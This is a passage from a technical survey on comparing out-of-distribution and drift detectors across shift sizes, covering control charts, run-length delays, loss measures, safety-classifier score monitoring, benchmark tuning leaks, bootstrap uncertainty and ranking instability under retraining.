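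An evaluation should state the space in which it measures shift magnitude, because this affects how to interpret a flat performance curve. If AUROC stays at 0.5 as the distance in chemical composition grows, either the network or the detector could be responsible. If it stays at 0.5 as the ID and OOD embeddings move apart, the network has preserved the shift and the detector is failing to use it. Elapsed time and prediction error can't show which is responsible, since neither measures how far the detector's inputs have moved.

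## Monitoring data streams: small and large changes

A detector that scores one input at a time can't reliably detect a small shift. In the Gaussian model from the statistical section, no detector has an AUROC above 0.76 for a shift of one standard deviation. A system that monitors a stream of inputs can do much better, because small deviations in the same direction add up. It then matters how soon the system raises an alarm.

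The usual measure of delay is the average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations before an alarm. The ARL should be short after a shift but long when there is no shift (the "in-control" ARL), because every alarm is then false. An in-control ARL of 370 means about one false alarm a year for a daily reading, or about one every six hours for a reading taken each minute. Hong's S-shaped curves for gradual drift show how often an alarm came before the end of a run, whereas the ARL also reflects how early it came.

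### Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts

Factories have long used control charts to monitor production. Suppose a reading x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in normal operation, and a shift changes the mean to δ. The reading could be a physical measurement or the standardised score of an OOD detector.

A Shewhart chart uses only the latest reading and raises an alarm if that reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The probability of an alarm at each reading is p = Φ(δ − 3) + Φ(−δ − 3), and the ARL is 1/p if the readings are independent.

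| Shift δ | Probability of an alarm per reading | ARL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0027 | 370 |
| 1 | 0.0228 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.5000 | 2 |

Individual run lengths vary widely around the ARL. With an in-control ARL of 370 readings, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 is 24%.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart uses earlier readings as well as the latest one. To detect an increase, it keeps a running total S that starts at zero. For each reading x, it adds x − k to S, where k is a fixed allowance, and resets S to zero if the result is negative. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. A second total does the same for decreases.

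For example, suppose k = 0.5 and h = 4.79, and the readings after a shift are 1.2, 0.4, 1.9, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1. The total goes from 0.7 to 0.6, 2.0, 2.3, 3.4 and 5.0, so the CUSUM chart raises an alarm at the sixth reading. The Shewhart chart raises no alarm because none of the readings exceeds 3.

An EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart also uses past readings. Its statistic is Q = λx + (1 − λ) × (previous Q), so readings count for less as they get older. A smaller λ gives past readings more weight, and λ = 1 makes the chart a Shewhart chart. The alarm limits are ±L√(λ/(2 − λ)), where L sets the false-alarm rate. With λ = 0.1 and L = 2.454, the chart raises an alarm when Q moves more than 0.56 from zero.

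### Delays at the same false-alarm rate

Any chart can react faster if its operator accepts more false alarms, so a fair comparison gives every chart the same in-control ARL. *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes* (Abeygunawardana, 2007) compared charts by simulation, each with an in-control ARL of 370. The shift occurred after each chart had been running for some time. The last two columns are for combinations of charts, discussed below.

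| Shift | Shewhart | CUSUM, k = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM, k = 1.25 | CUSUM (k = 0.5) and Shewhart | Four CUSUMs and Shewhart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 156 | 25.4 | 33.8 | 90.8 | 39.1 | 29.5 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 10.4 | 9.21 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 6.32 | 4.88 | 3.54 | 3.30 | 3.58 | 3.43 |
| 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.91 | 2.76 | 2.25 | 2.57 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.55 | 1.80 | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

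The CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 takes 9 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the Shewhart chart takes 44. For a shift of four standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is faster by 0.6 of a reading on average. It becomes the faster chart somewhere between 2.5 and 4 standard deviations.

Detection delay has a minimum, much as AUROC has a maximum of 1, because no chart can detect a shift before the first shifted reading. The differences in delay between charts therefore shrink as the shift grows. But a different chart becomes the fastest before those differences vanish, so anyone who tested only small shifts would choose the wrong chart for large ones.

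### Why a CUSUM chart is tuned to one shift

The allowance k comes from the likelihood ratio. For a shift in the mean from 0 to Δ, the log-likelihood ratio of one reading x is Δ(x − Δ/2). Summing these ratios is the same, apart from the factor Δ, as summing x − k with k = Δ/2. A CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 therefore accumulates evidence for a shift of one standard deviation. Moustakides proved in 1986 that setting k = Δ/2 gives the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a shift of Δ at a given in-control ARL.

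A value of k chosen for one shift is no longer the best at other shifts. After a shift of δ, the total rises by δ − k per reading on average, so an alarm takes roughly h/(δ − k) readings if δ is well above k. The chart with k = 0.2 needs a high limit, h = 9.41, to avoid false alarms, so even a shift of 4 takes about 9.41/3.8 = 2.5 readings to detect, close to the simulated 2.55. With k = 1.25, the total tends to fall at a shift of 0.5, so an alarm requires an unusual run of high readings.

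When a CUSUM chart's running total is zero, a single reading raises an alarm only if it exceeds h + k, which is 5.29 for the chart with k = 0.5 and 3.24 for the one with k = 1.25. The Shewhart chart, which is in effect a CUSUM chart with k = 3 and h = 0, has a threshold of only 3.

### Running several charts at once

An operator who doesn't know the size of the next shift can run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM chart together and respond to whichever raises an alarm first, but this produces more false alarms. Abeygunawardana started with a CUSUM chart that had an in-control ARL of 1,000. Adding a Shewhart chart with the same ARL cut the joint ARL to 510, and then adding a second CUSUM chart cut it to 384.

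Each chart needs wider limits to restore a joint ARL of 370. For the pair in the table, the Shewhart limit rises from 3 to 3.19 and the CUSUM limit from 4.79 to 5.42. The pair is therefore slightly slower than the better single chart at shifts of 1 and 4, but much faster than the worse one. Four CUSUM charts with different allowances, together with a Shewhart chart, do better still at a shift of 0.5. Abeygunawardana found little benefit in adding more charts, since a scheme with nine CUSUM charts had almost the same delays.

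*CUSUM and EWMA Multi-Charts for Detecting a Range of Mean Shifts* (Han, Tsung and colleagues, 2007) proves that a set of such charts can quickly approach the theoretical limit on performance, and gives an equation for choosing the allowances.

### Quadratic loss over a range of shifts

Choosing between charts whose delays cross requires some way to weigh one shift against another. Chen and Chen (2007), in *Design of EWMA and CUSUM control charts subject to random shift sizes*, do this by estimating the damage that occurs before the alarm. They assume that each item costs w times its squared deviation from the target. With a shift of s and a standard deviation of σ, the average cost per item is w(s² + σ²). Multiplying by the delay and averaging over the possible shifts gives:

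expected loss = ∫ ARL(s) × w(s² + σ²) × g(s) ds

Here g(s) is the probability density of a shift of size s. A large shift does more damage per item but usually lasts for fewer items.

Applying the loss formula to Abeygunawardana's delays, with w = σ = 1, gives these losses for two shift sizes:

| Shift | Shewhart | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM and Shewhart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
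| 4 | 20.2 | 30.6 | 21.1 |

If these are the only shifts that occur, the CUSUM chart has the lowest expected loss when fewer than 16% of them are large, the Shewhart chart when more than about 99% are, and the combination in between. Each chart's delays are the same in all three cases, so only the assumed mix of shifts determines which chart is best.

Chen and Chen also found that the best chart depends on how shift sizes are weighted. They set the in-control ARL to 500 and compared designs by average loss. With equal weight on shifts from 0.25 to 4 standard deviations, the best chart was an EWMA with λ = 0.12. When they ignored shifts above 2 standard deviations, it was an EWMA with a longer memory (λ = 0.06), and when they ignored shifts below 2, it was a CUSUM chart. When detectors are ranked by a weighted average of AUROC, the ranking can also depend on the weights.

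Uncertainty about the shift size also changes the best chart settings. If every shift is exactly one standard deviation, the best EWMA chart has λ = 0.13. If shifts are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 1, the best λ is only 0.04, because many shifts are then close to zero and take a long time to detect. Designing for this uncertainty helps moderately. For shifts centred on one standard deviation, Chen and Chen's designs reduced the expected loss by at most 11.3% for EWMA charts and 13% for CUSUM charts, and by no more than 1% when the sizes varied very widely.

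The formula also has the weakness of counting ordinary variation along with the shift. The Shewhart chart takes about 310 readings to detect a shift of 0.2, which gives a loss of 310 × 1.04 = 322, but 310 of that would have occurred over the same number of readings without any shift. Tiny, almost harmless shifts can therefore dominate the total. Extra quadratic loss leaves out the σ² term, which reduces the loss in this example to about 12. *Dual multivariate CUSUM mean charts* (2019) reports extra quadratic loss alongside the ARL and an average of relative delays.

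### Loss relative to another chart

Relative measures compare delays directly and need no cost per item. The relative loss of chart a against chart b at one shift is:

relative loss = (delay of a − delay of b) / delay of b

Averaging this ratio over several shifts can make either chart look slower, depending on which is in the denominator. At shifts of 2 and 4, the CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 takes 0.56 and 1.51 times as long as the Shewhart chart, so it looks 4% slower on average. Reversing the comparison gives ratios of 1.79 and 0.66, which make the Shewhart chart look 22% slower on average.

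*Comparison of Optimised Composite Control Charts* (MacNaughton, 2008) points out that average ratios can lead to such contradictions and proposes dividing the difference between the two delays by their mean. Swapping the charts then changes only the sign of the result. By this measure, the CUSUM chart in the example is about 8% faster. MacNaughton found that the best combination of three CUSUM charts outperformed the best combination of three EWMA charts by 5.0% on the same measure.

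Another solution is to compare every chart with the same reference. MacNaughton used a CUSUM chart with k = 1.1, and also tried the shortest delay that any of 15 CUSUM charts achieved at each shift. The table below applies the second approach to Abeygunawardana's results, with the fastest single chart at each shift as the reference.

| Shift | Shewhart | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM and Shewhart | Four CUSUMs and Shewhart |
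|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 514% | 33% | 54% | 16% |
| 1 | 378% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| 4 | 0% | 51% | 4% | 5% |
| Average | 248% | 24% | 20% | 10% |

The larger combination is never more than 16% slower than the best single chart, so it is a good choice when the size of the shift is unknown. The pair has a lower average loss than the CUSUM chart alone, but only because the average includes the shift of 4. Without that shift, the average loss is 26% for the pair and 15% for the CUSUM chart. An equal-weight average also assumes that each shift size is equally likely.

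Relative loss also depends on how delay is counted. MacNaughton subtracts one from the ARL because even a perfect chart needs one reading. At a shift of 4, this reduces the delays of the CUSUM and Shewhart charts to 0.80 and 0.19. The CUSUM chart's relative loss then rises from 51% to 321%, although the difference between the two delays is still 0.61 of a reading.

### Estimating what is normal

Abeygunawardana's comparisons assume that the operator knows the normal mean and standard deviation exactly. In practice, the operator estimates them from a sample, so charts with the same nominal in-control ARL can have very different false-alarm rates.

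A Shewhart chart with limits at 2.807 standard deviations has an in-control ARL of 200. If the estimated standard deviation is 10% too low, the true ARL is about 87, and if it is 10% too high, about 496. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A head-to-head comparative study of the conditional performance of control charts*, calculated how much the in-control ARL would vary between operators who collected different samples. For the Shewhart chart, the standard deviation of the ARL was 1,362 when each sample had 50 single readings and 66 when it had 100 groups of five. The ARL varied less for CUSUM and EWMA charts.

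Errors in the estimated mean affect charts with a memory more than charts without one. If the estimate is wrong by 0.2 standard deviations, normal readings look like a permanent shift of 0.2. In Abeygunawardana's simulations, such a shift reduces the ARL from 370 to 163 for the CUSUM chart with k = 0.5, but only to 310 for the Shewhart chart. The apparent advantage of charts with a memory at small shifts may therefore come partly from a baseline error that also produces more false alarms.

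### Drift detectors with unequal false alarms

Software for monitoring machine-learning models often compares a day's batch of inputs with a reference dataset. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* tested five methods on the census data mentioned earlier, with 200 records a day:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
- The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of records in each of ten bins.
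- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all features together using kernels.
- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the new batch from the reference data.

The experiment gradually increased age over ten days, up to a final shift of 5 to 20 years. The true-positive rate is the share of drift days with an alarm, so it includes days before the shift reached its full size.

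| Detector | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | False-alarm days out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| PSI | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| LSDD | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Adversarial validation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.0 |
| MMD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 to 0.4 |

The detectors need very different shift sizes to reach similar rates. LSDD reaches a rate of 0.48 with a 10-year change in age, while adversarial validation needs a 20-year change to reach 0.46. MMD never responds, which the study attributes to its default kernel settings. Differences in scale may also contribute. One of the 14 features is a census weight that typically has six digits, and the description of the preprocessing doesn't mention rescaling. If this feature dominates the distances, a 20-year change in age would barely alter them.

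PSI catches more cases than KS at the smallest shift, 5 years, and fewer at the others, but it raises false alarms on 5.3% of normal days, compared with 0.7% for KS. Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, if KS had the same false-alarm rate as PSI, its detection rate at 5 years would rise from 30% to about 63%. KS would then lead at that shift too, since PSI catches 40%.

This correction is uncertain. The KS false-alarm rate is based on one false-alarm day in 150, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.7%. If that were the true rate, the corrected KS figure would be only 0.36, and PSI would still rank higher. A test of small shifts needs many more normal days to show which detector ranks higher.

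A fixed PSI threshold also gives different false-alarm rates at different batch sizes. When nothing has changed, sampling noise alone gives a ten-bin PSI an average of about 9/n for a batch of n records and a large reference set. That is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200, while the usual alarm threshold is 0.2 regardless of n. With 14 features to check, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days at a batch size of 50, but on only 1.6 days at 200. With batches of 50, its true-positive rate would be close to 1 for any shift, so that rate would not measure its ability to detect drift.

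Fourteen independent KS tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days, far more often than the study reports. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, should reduce false alarms. The study concludes that it does, but the corrected and uncorrected counts are identical at all ten batch sizes. This may be because the software had already applied a correction to both.

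Mean delay can also be misleading when a detector misses some shifts entirely. At 5 years, the mean delay is 7.0 days for LSDD and 7.4 days for KS, although LSDD raises alarms on far fewer drift days. The averages probably leave out runs without an alarm, since those runs have no delay to measure.

### Monitoring safety classifiers

Missing delays are a bigger problem in a study of safety classifiers, which check whether text sent to a language model is harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied a KS test to the scores of four classifiers, comparing the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set from the start of the stream. The four classifiers, five types of shift, 20 random seeds and two window lengths gave 800 combinations.

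The monitor raised an alarm after the shift in 91.5% of cases. Leong also ran a matching stream without a shift for each case and counted a detection only if that stream raised no alarm, which lowered the rate to 86.8%. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

These figures come from a large, artificial change. The reference prompts were benign and most of the shifted ones were harmful, so the monitor may have responded to the larger share of harmful text even if the classifier was working well. Leong therefore presents the result as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

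The window also limits how fast the monitor can react. If the new scores don't overlap with the old ones, the KS statistic is roughly the share of the window that the new scores fill. With a threshold of 0.3 and a window of 100, for example, the monitor would need about 30 shifted prompts to raise an alarm, however large the shift, while a Shewhart chart on the same scores could respond to the first shifted prompt.

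Which types of shift took longest to detect appeared to depend on the classifier. Among cases where the shift was detected, the interaction between shift type and classifier explained 18.6% of the variance in delay. But the cases where the shift was never detected were probably among the hardest, and leaving them out can distort the order of difficulty. When Leong's analysis allowed for them, the interaction explained only 2% to 3%. The results are a reason to test each classifier separately, but weak evidence that the order changes between classifiers. The five shift types also have no common scale of magnitude, so their results don't form a curve of performance against shift size.

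On streams without a shift, the calibrated KS monitor had false-alarm rates of 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier, so some of the differences in delay between classifiers may reflect looser thresholds. The false-alarm rate rose by a factor of 5.4 on more varied traffic, like that of a real service, unless Leong recalibrated the threshold on similar traffic.

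## How to compare detectors over a range of shift sizes

When two detectors' performance curves cross, which detector looks better depends on which shift sizes researchers test and how they combine the results. Researchers should therefore choose the shift scale, the levels to test and the averaging method before they see any scores, because someone who already knows the scores can usually find choices that favour a preferred detector. They should then measure each detector's whole curve before summarising it.

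### Conditions to fix first

A performance curve applies only to the ID dataset it was measured on. De la Jara and colleagues used the same OOD collection with several ID datasets, but the OOD images' distance from the ID data still varied between datasets. Researchers also need to decide in advance whether to count misclassified ID images, since this choice alone can change which detector ranks first.

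In use, an operator sets one threshold from ID data and keeps it whatever shift arrives. FPR@95 with OOD inputs as positives instead picks a new threshold at each shift size, using OOD data that the operator wouldn't have. A comparison closer to real use sets each detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, say, 1% of ID inputs flagged, and then measures the share of OOD inputs it catches at each shift size. AUROC can be reported alongside this share.

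The threshold should be estimated from a large number of ID inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a 1% false-alarm rate leaves only ten above the threshold, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 inputs, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. With too few inputs, one detector may appear more sensitive only because its threshold is looser, as happened with some of the drift detectors in the previous section.

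The measure of shift size must not depend on the detectors being compared. If researchers sort datasets by how well softmax confidence detects them, its performance curve will rise by construction. Distance in CLIP's feature space avoids this problem, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that it may not match the cues the classifier uses. For example, a classifier that relies on texture can be confident about images that CLIP places far away if they share a texture with an ID class. They suggest grouping the OOD datasets by how hard they are to detect with held-out models and checking whether those groups agree with the CLIP groups, but they did not run this check.

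### A zero-shift control and a range of levels

The lowest level should be no shift, meaning fresh ID inputs that go through the same processing as the shifted ones. For example, if the program that blurs images also compresses them, the unshifted images should pass through it with the blur set to zero. Otherwise a detector could respond to the compression instead of the blur.

The control should give an AUROC near 0.5 against other ID inputs. With 1,000 inputs in each set, 95% of values should fall between about 0.475 and 0.525 if sampling error is the only source of variation. A value well outside that range means the detector is responding to something other than the intended shift. In the simulated lander, PEDM was the best detector after Mittag and colleagues controlled for time, with an average AUROC of 0.874. Before they controlled for time, the detector that responded mostly to elapsed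 time had an even higher average.

The other shift levels should take detection performance from near chance to near its maximum, with several levels in between, where the curves are steepest and most likely to cross. A pilot run with a detector that isn't in the comparison can locate this range without favouring any detector that is.

The maximum may be lower than 1 if some OOD images show objects from the training classes. *In or Out?*, which introduced the NINCO dataset, reports that more than half of the images in some popular OOD test sets for ImageNet contain objects from ImageNet classes. Looking through a sample of images from each shift level before interpreting the curve would reveal this problem.

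### Tuning without the test shifts

Many detectors have settings, such as a temperature or the number of neighbours, and some benchmarks supply OOD data for choosing them. The usual precaution is to tune on one part of an OOD dataset and test on the rest. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) argues that this isn't enough. Splitting the dataset stops a detector from memorising individual images, but a feature that identifies the dataset as a whole, such as the look of house-number photographs, works equally well on both parts.

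The paper addresses this by fitting detectors on some OOD datasets and testing them on another that is held out entirely. Across a sequence of methods for combining signals, performance rises under the usual check but not on the held-out dataset. In a comparison across shift sizes, the equivalent is to tune on one type of change, such as blur, and test on others. Tuning on blur level 2 and testing on blur level 4 would still fit the detector to the direction of the test shift.

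Choosing when to stop training can leak information in the same way. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) studied detectors of anomalous graphs, which are networks of connected points such as molecules. Using test labels to choose the training checkpoint raised the score of each of four detectors by at least 2 points on average, with every random seed. Part of this gain is luck, since for two detectors, SIGNET and GOOD-D, a checkpoint chosen this way for one seed did worse on another seed than the last checkpoint did.

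Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tune every score using only ID images, choosing the settings that best identify the classifier's mistakes. This is fair to all the detectors, although the best settings for finding mistakes may not be the best for finding new classes.

### Two detectors at five levels

Suppose two detectors, A and B, have these AUROCs at five levels of one type of shift. The last column is A's error (1 − AUROC) divided by B's.

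| Level | A | B | A − B | Ratio of errors, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | +0.07 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.70 | +0.04 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 | −0.02 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.04 | 5.0 |

With straight lines between the levels, the curves cross at level 2.67, where both detectors have an AUROC of 0.81.

Readers who saw only the level 1 results would conclude that A is better and that both detectors are poor, without learning that B makes almost no mistakes on large shifts. If they saw only the level 5 results, they would conclude that B is better and that the problem is nearly solved, although B is close to chance at level 1. Reporting both levels would show that the ranking reverses, but not at which level, so an operator who expects shifts around level 3 still wouldn't know which detector to choose.

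### How certain a gap is

A paired bootstrap estimates how much the AUROC gap between two detectors would vary with a different test sample. The researcher draws the same number of ID inputs from the test set at random, with replacement, does the same for the OOD inputs at each shift level, and recalculates both detectors' AUROCs on the resampled data. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms an interval for the gap. Each repetition produces a whole curve for each detector, so the repetitions also give intervals for the curves' averages and for the point where they cross.

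Using the same inputs for both detectors matters because an unusual input tends to affect both scores. The table uses a standard approximation for 200 ID and 200 OOD inputs per level. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.7 between the sampling errors of the two AUROCs.

| Level | B's lead | 95% interval, separate test sets | 95% interval, same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
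| 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.06 |

Even with paired inputs, the test can't show which detector is better at level 3. The resampling also has to match how the data were collected. If 200 images come from ten videos, the researcher should resample whole videos, because frames from one video are nearly identical.

When AUROCs are close to 1, a few inputs can change the comparison. With 200 OOD inputs, a single one that scores below every ID input lowers the AUROC by 1/200, so a difference between 0.995 and 1.000 may come from one image. If a detector separates the test set perfectly, every bootstrap sample is also perfectly separated, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 and understates the uncertainty. The rule of three is a better guide. If a detector with a fixed threshold misses none of m independent OOD inputs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/m, or 3% for 100 inputs.

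The detector's reference set, the ID examples from which it computes class centres or neighbours, is another source of uncertainty. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, resampled this set 200 times and recorded the standard deviation T of each input's score. For a detector based on the distance to the nearest class centre, T is approximately the spread of that class in the input's direction, divided by the square root of the number of reference examples in the class. (A detector that also uses the centre of all the data has a second term.)

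In DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, the classes have between 80 and 4,693 reference examples. If the classes have equal spread, scores that depend on the smallest class are 7.7 times as unstable as those that depend on the largest. The full formula explained 92% of the variance in measured instability, compared with 28% when Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average.

The chance that a different reference set would reverse the verdict on an input with score s is about Φ(−|s − t|/T), where t is the threshold and T is the standard deviation of the score across reference sets. A score two standard deviations from the threshold has a 2.3% chance of reversal. With a quarter as many reference examples, T doubles and the chance rises to 16%. Far-OOD inputs tend to lie in directions where the classes vary little, so they get the highest distance scores and the most reproducible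 verdicts. Verdicts on near-OOD inputs are less reproducible, so they need the larger reference set.

### Retraining can change the ranking

All these intervals treat the trained network as fixed. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) instead applied seven detectors to each of ten networks, each trained on a different random train-test split of the ID dataset. They made each split by merging the original training and test images and dividing them again at random in the original proportions.

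The results below are for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. "Spread" is the highest AUROC minus the lowest over the ten splits, and rank 1 is best.

| Detector | SVHN: mean | Spread | Ranks | CIFAR-100: mean | Spread | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.870 | 0.077 | 1–6 | 0.879 | 0.011 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.868 | 0.053 | 1–5 | 0.830 | 0.088 | 4–5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.867 | 0.117 | 1–6 | 0.821 | 0.131 | 4–5 |
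| Maximum logit | 0.863 | 0.088 | 2–5 | 0.885 | 0.015 | 2 |
| Energy | 0.863 | 0.088 | 2–5 | 0.886 | 0.015 | 1 |
| Local outlier factor, cosine | 0.823 | 0.160 | 1–7 | 0.770 | 0.160 | 6 |
| Local outlier factor, Euclidean | 0.759 | 0.139 | 6–7 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 7 |

The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, but four of the seven detectors ranked first on house numbers (SVHN) in at least one split. On CIFAR-100, the closer dataset, the order hardly changed, even though some AUROCs varied just as much. The order changed more on SVHN because five detectors have mean AUROCs within 0.01 of each other there, so small changes reorder them. With a second kind of network trained on CIFAR-100, the top three detectors also changed places on the closer test dataset, so near-OOD rankings aren't always stable.

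Changing only the random seed had an even larger effect in one case. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC on SVHN varied by 0.50 over ten seeds, and its rank ranged from first to last. When Szyc and colleagues kept the same network and drew 10,000 OOD images at random 100 times, AUROCs varied by only about 0.01. An ordinary bootstrap on test images measures this smaller variation, so it can show that detector A beats detector B on one trained network, but not that A would win after retraining.

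They suggest that retraining leaves a classifier's decisions stable but changes the arrangement of its features, on which distance-based detectors depend. The effect also occurs with text. Across eight versions of the language model BERT, trained to classify news articles into three topics, the AUROC of softmax confidence on a fourth topic varied by 0.36. Detector rankings also depend on the metric. Softmax confidence has the highest mean AUROC on SVHN in the table, but Szyc and colleagues report in their supplement that it ranks only fifth by true-negative rate at a 95% true-positive rate.

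These variations are large compared with the margins by which detectors usually win. Szyc and colleagues collected the leads of the best detector over the second best from the first version of OpenOOD:

| ID data | Near-OOD: best AUROC | Lead | Far-OOD: best AUROC | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.998 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.905 | 0.025 | 0.928 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.810 | 0.009 | 0.824 | 0.002 |
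| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.009 | 0.984 | 0.004 |

The lead is smaller on far-OOD data in all four cases, which makes the far-OOD winner especially uncertain. The ceiling effect could explain the smaller lead for MNIST and ImageNet, but not for CIFAR-100, where the best detector's AUROC is far below 1.

Other studies also suggest that rankings can be unstable. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) ran 1,000 simulations per method, each with its own split of classes into known and unknown. It then repeatedly drew five simulations per method and picked the method with the best average as the winner, as an ordinary paper would. On Tiny ImageNet, under a metric based on precision and recall, every method had more than a 15% chance of winning, including the softmax baseline. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) finds that rankings are also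 unstable in deep learning more generally, most of all when the leading models perform similarly.

The largest recent test concerns anomaly detection on tabular data. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) ran seven detectors on 690 datasets and varied which datasets they included, the detectors' settings, the metric and the seed. Five of the seven detectors each came first in more than 10% of the benchmark configurations, so the winner depended on the configuration. Of the other two, one came first in only one of 1,016 configurations and the other never did.

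Seeds mattered very little there. This seems to contradict Szyc and colleagues, but these were light methods, such as nearest neighbours and isolation forests, that don't depend on the features of a trained neural network, and each configuration's results were averaged over many datasets. The choice of datasets and the detectors' settings mattered most. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets, far more than any image benchmark described here uses.

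Long and colleagues give no error bars for IS-OOD because they found that the seed didn't affect their results. This is compatible with Szyc and colleagues' findings if the seed only changed which images Long and colleagues sampled, not how the classifier was trained. An experimenter who makes a claim about a detection method in general needs to retrain the network several times and plot the spread of the curves. Retraining is unnecessary if the claim is about one deployed network.

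### Choosing a summary

Once the curves and their uncertainty are known, a single number can help with a particular decision. These are the main candidates, applied to detectors A and B:

| Summary | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over levels | 0.816 | 0.814 | Which is better if every level is equally common? |
| Worst level | 0.62 | 0.55 | What performance can the operator count on at any tested level? |
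| Weighted mean, mostly small shifts | 0.733 | 0.701 | Which is better for a stated mix of shifts? |
| Weighted mean, mostly large shifts | 0.896 | 0.924 | Which is better for a stated mix of shifts? |
| Level needed for an AUROC of 0.80 | 2.55 | 2.59 | How small a shift can it detect moderately well? |
| Level needed for an AUROC of 0.95 | 5.00 | 3.89 | How small a shift can it detect reliably? |
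| Mean log-odds | 1.73 | 2.14 | Which makes proportionally fewer errors? |

The weighted mean for mostly small shifts uses weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 for levels 1 to 5, and the one for mostly large shifts uses the same weights in reverse order. Detector A leads by 0.032 with the first set and detector B leads by 0.027 with the second, so the choice of weights alone changes which detector ranks higher.

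If the ID data are the same at every level, a weighted mean of the AUROCs equals the AUROC on a pooled set of OOD inputs, where each level's share of the pool is its weight. This isn't true if the ID data shift too, as in the tests with changed lighting.

The plain mean isn't neutral, because the benchmark's choice of levels determines how much weight each shift size gets. If researchers add a level 6, where A scores 0.96 and B scores 1.00, B moves ahead with a mean of 0.845 to A's 0.840. If they drop level 5 instead, A leads by 0.782 to 0.770. A near tie in the mean also doesn't show that two detectors are interchangeable. Here, A leads by 0.07 at level 1, and B leads by 0.04 at each of levels 4 and 5.

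A detector's performance at its worst level is useful to report when any tested shift could occur and a failure at any of them would be serious. For detectors whose performance rises with shift size, the worst level is the smallest one. A benchmark with a very small first level would give every detector a worst value near 0.5.

An operator with a fixed AUROC requirement can compare detectors by the shift level at which each one reaches it. A's AUROC rises by 0.11 from level 2 to level 3 and reaches 0.80 after the first 0.06 of that rise, so linear interpolation gives a level of 2 + 0.06/0.11 = 2.55. For B, the level is 2 + 0.10/0.17 = 2.59. With 200 inputs per set, this difference of 0.04 is well within sampling error, which alone moves A's figure by about 0.2 of a level. A reaches 0.95 at level 5, and B reaches it at 3 + 0.08/0.09 = 3.89.

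The conclusion therefore depends on both the target and the scale. A difference of 1.11 levels is a ratio of 2.2 in physical size if each level doubles the shift, but it can't be converted to a ratio if the levels are only labels such as "mild" and "severe". If a detector never reaches the target, its result should be reported as "above level 5". Extending its curve would be risky because many scores flatten or reverse.

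Error ratios and log-odds show differences between detectors that are hard to see when AUROCs are close to 1. The log-odds of an AUROC are ln[AUROC/(1 − AUROC)], which has no upper limit. These measures are useful when errors matter even at a low rate, for example when a system checks millions of inputs. But they give great weight to the easiest level, and level 5 supplies about 80% of B's net lead in mean log-odds. Small errors in a high AUROC also change them a lot. If B's true AUROC at level 5 were 0.98, the error ratio there would be 2.5 instead of 5, and 200 inputs per set are too few to reliably distinguish 0.98 from the measured AUROC.

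These summaries don't help if they measure the wrong task. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) compared six monitors across 27 OOD datasets and two networks. For each pair of monitors, it tested which was better at detecting OOD inputs and which was better at detecting the network's errors. The two sets of results differed, and the paper concludes that OOD experiments aren't a reliable way to choose a monitor for catching errors. An operator who cares about errors should compute the same curves with wrong predictions as the positives.

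### Rank tests and tied winners

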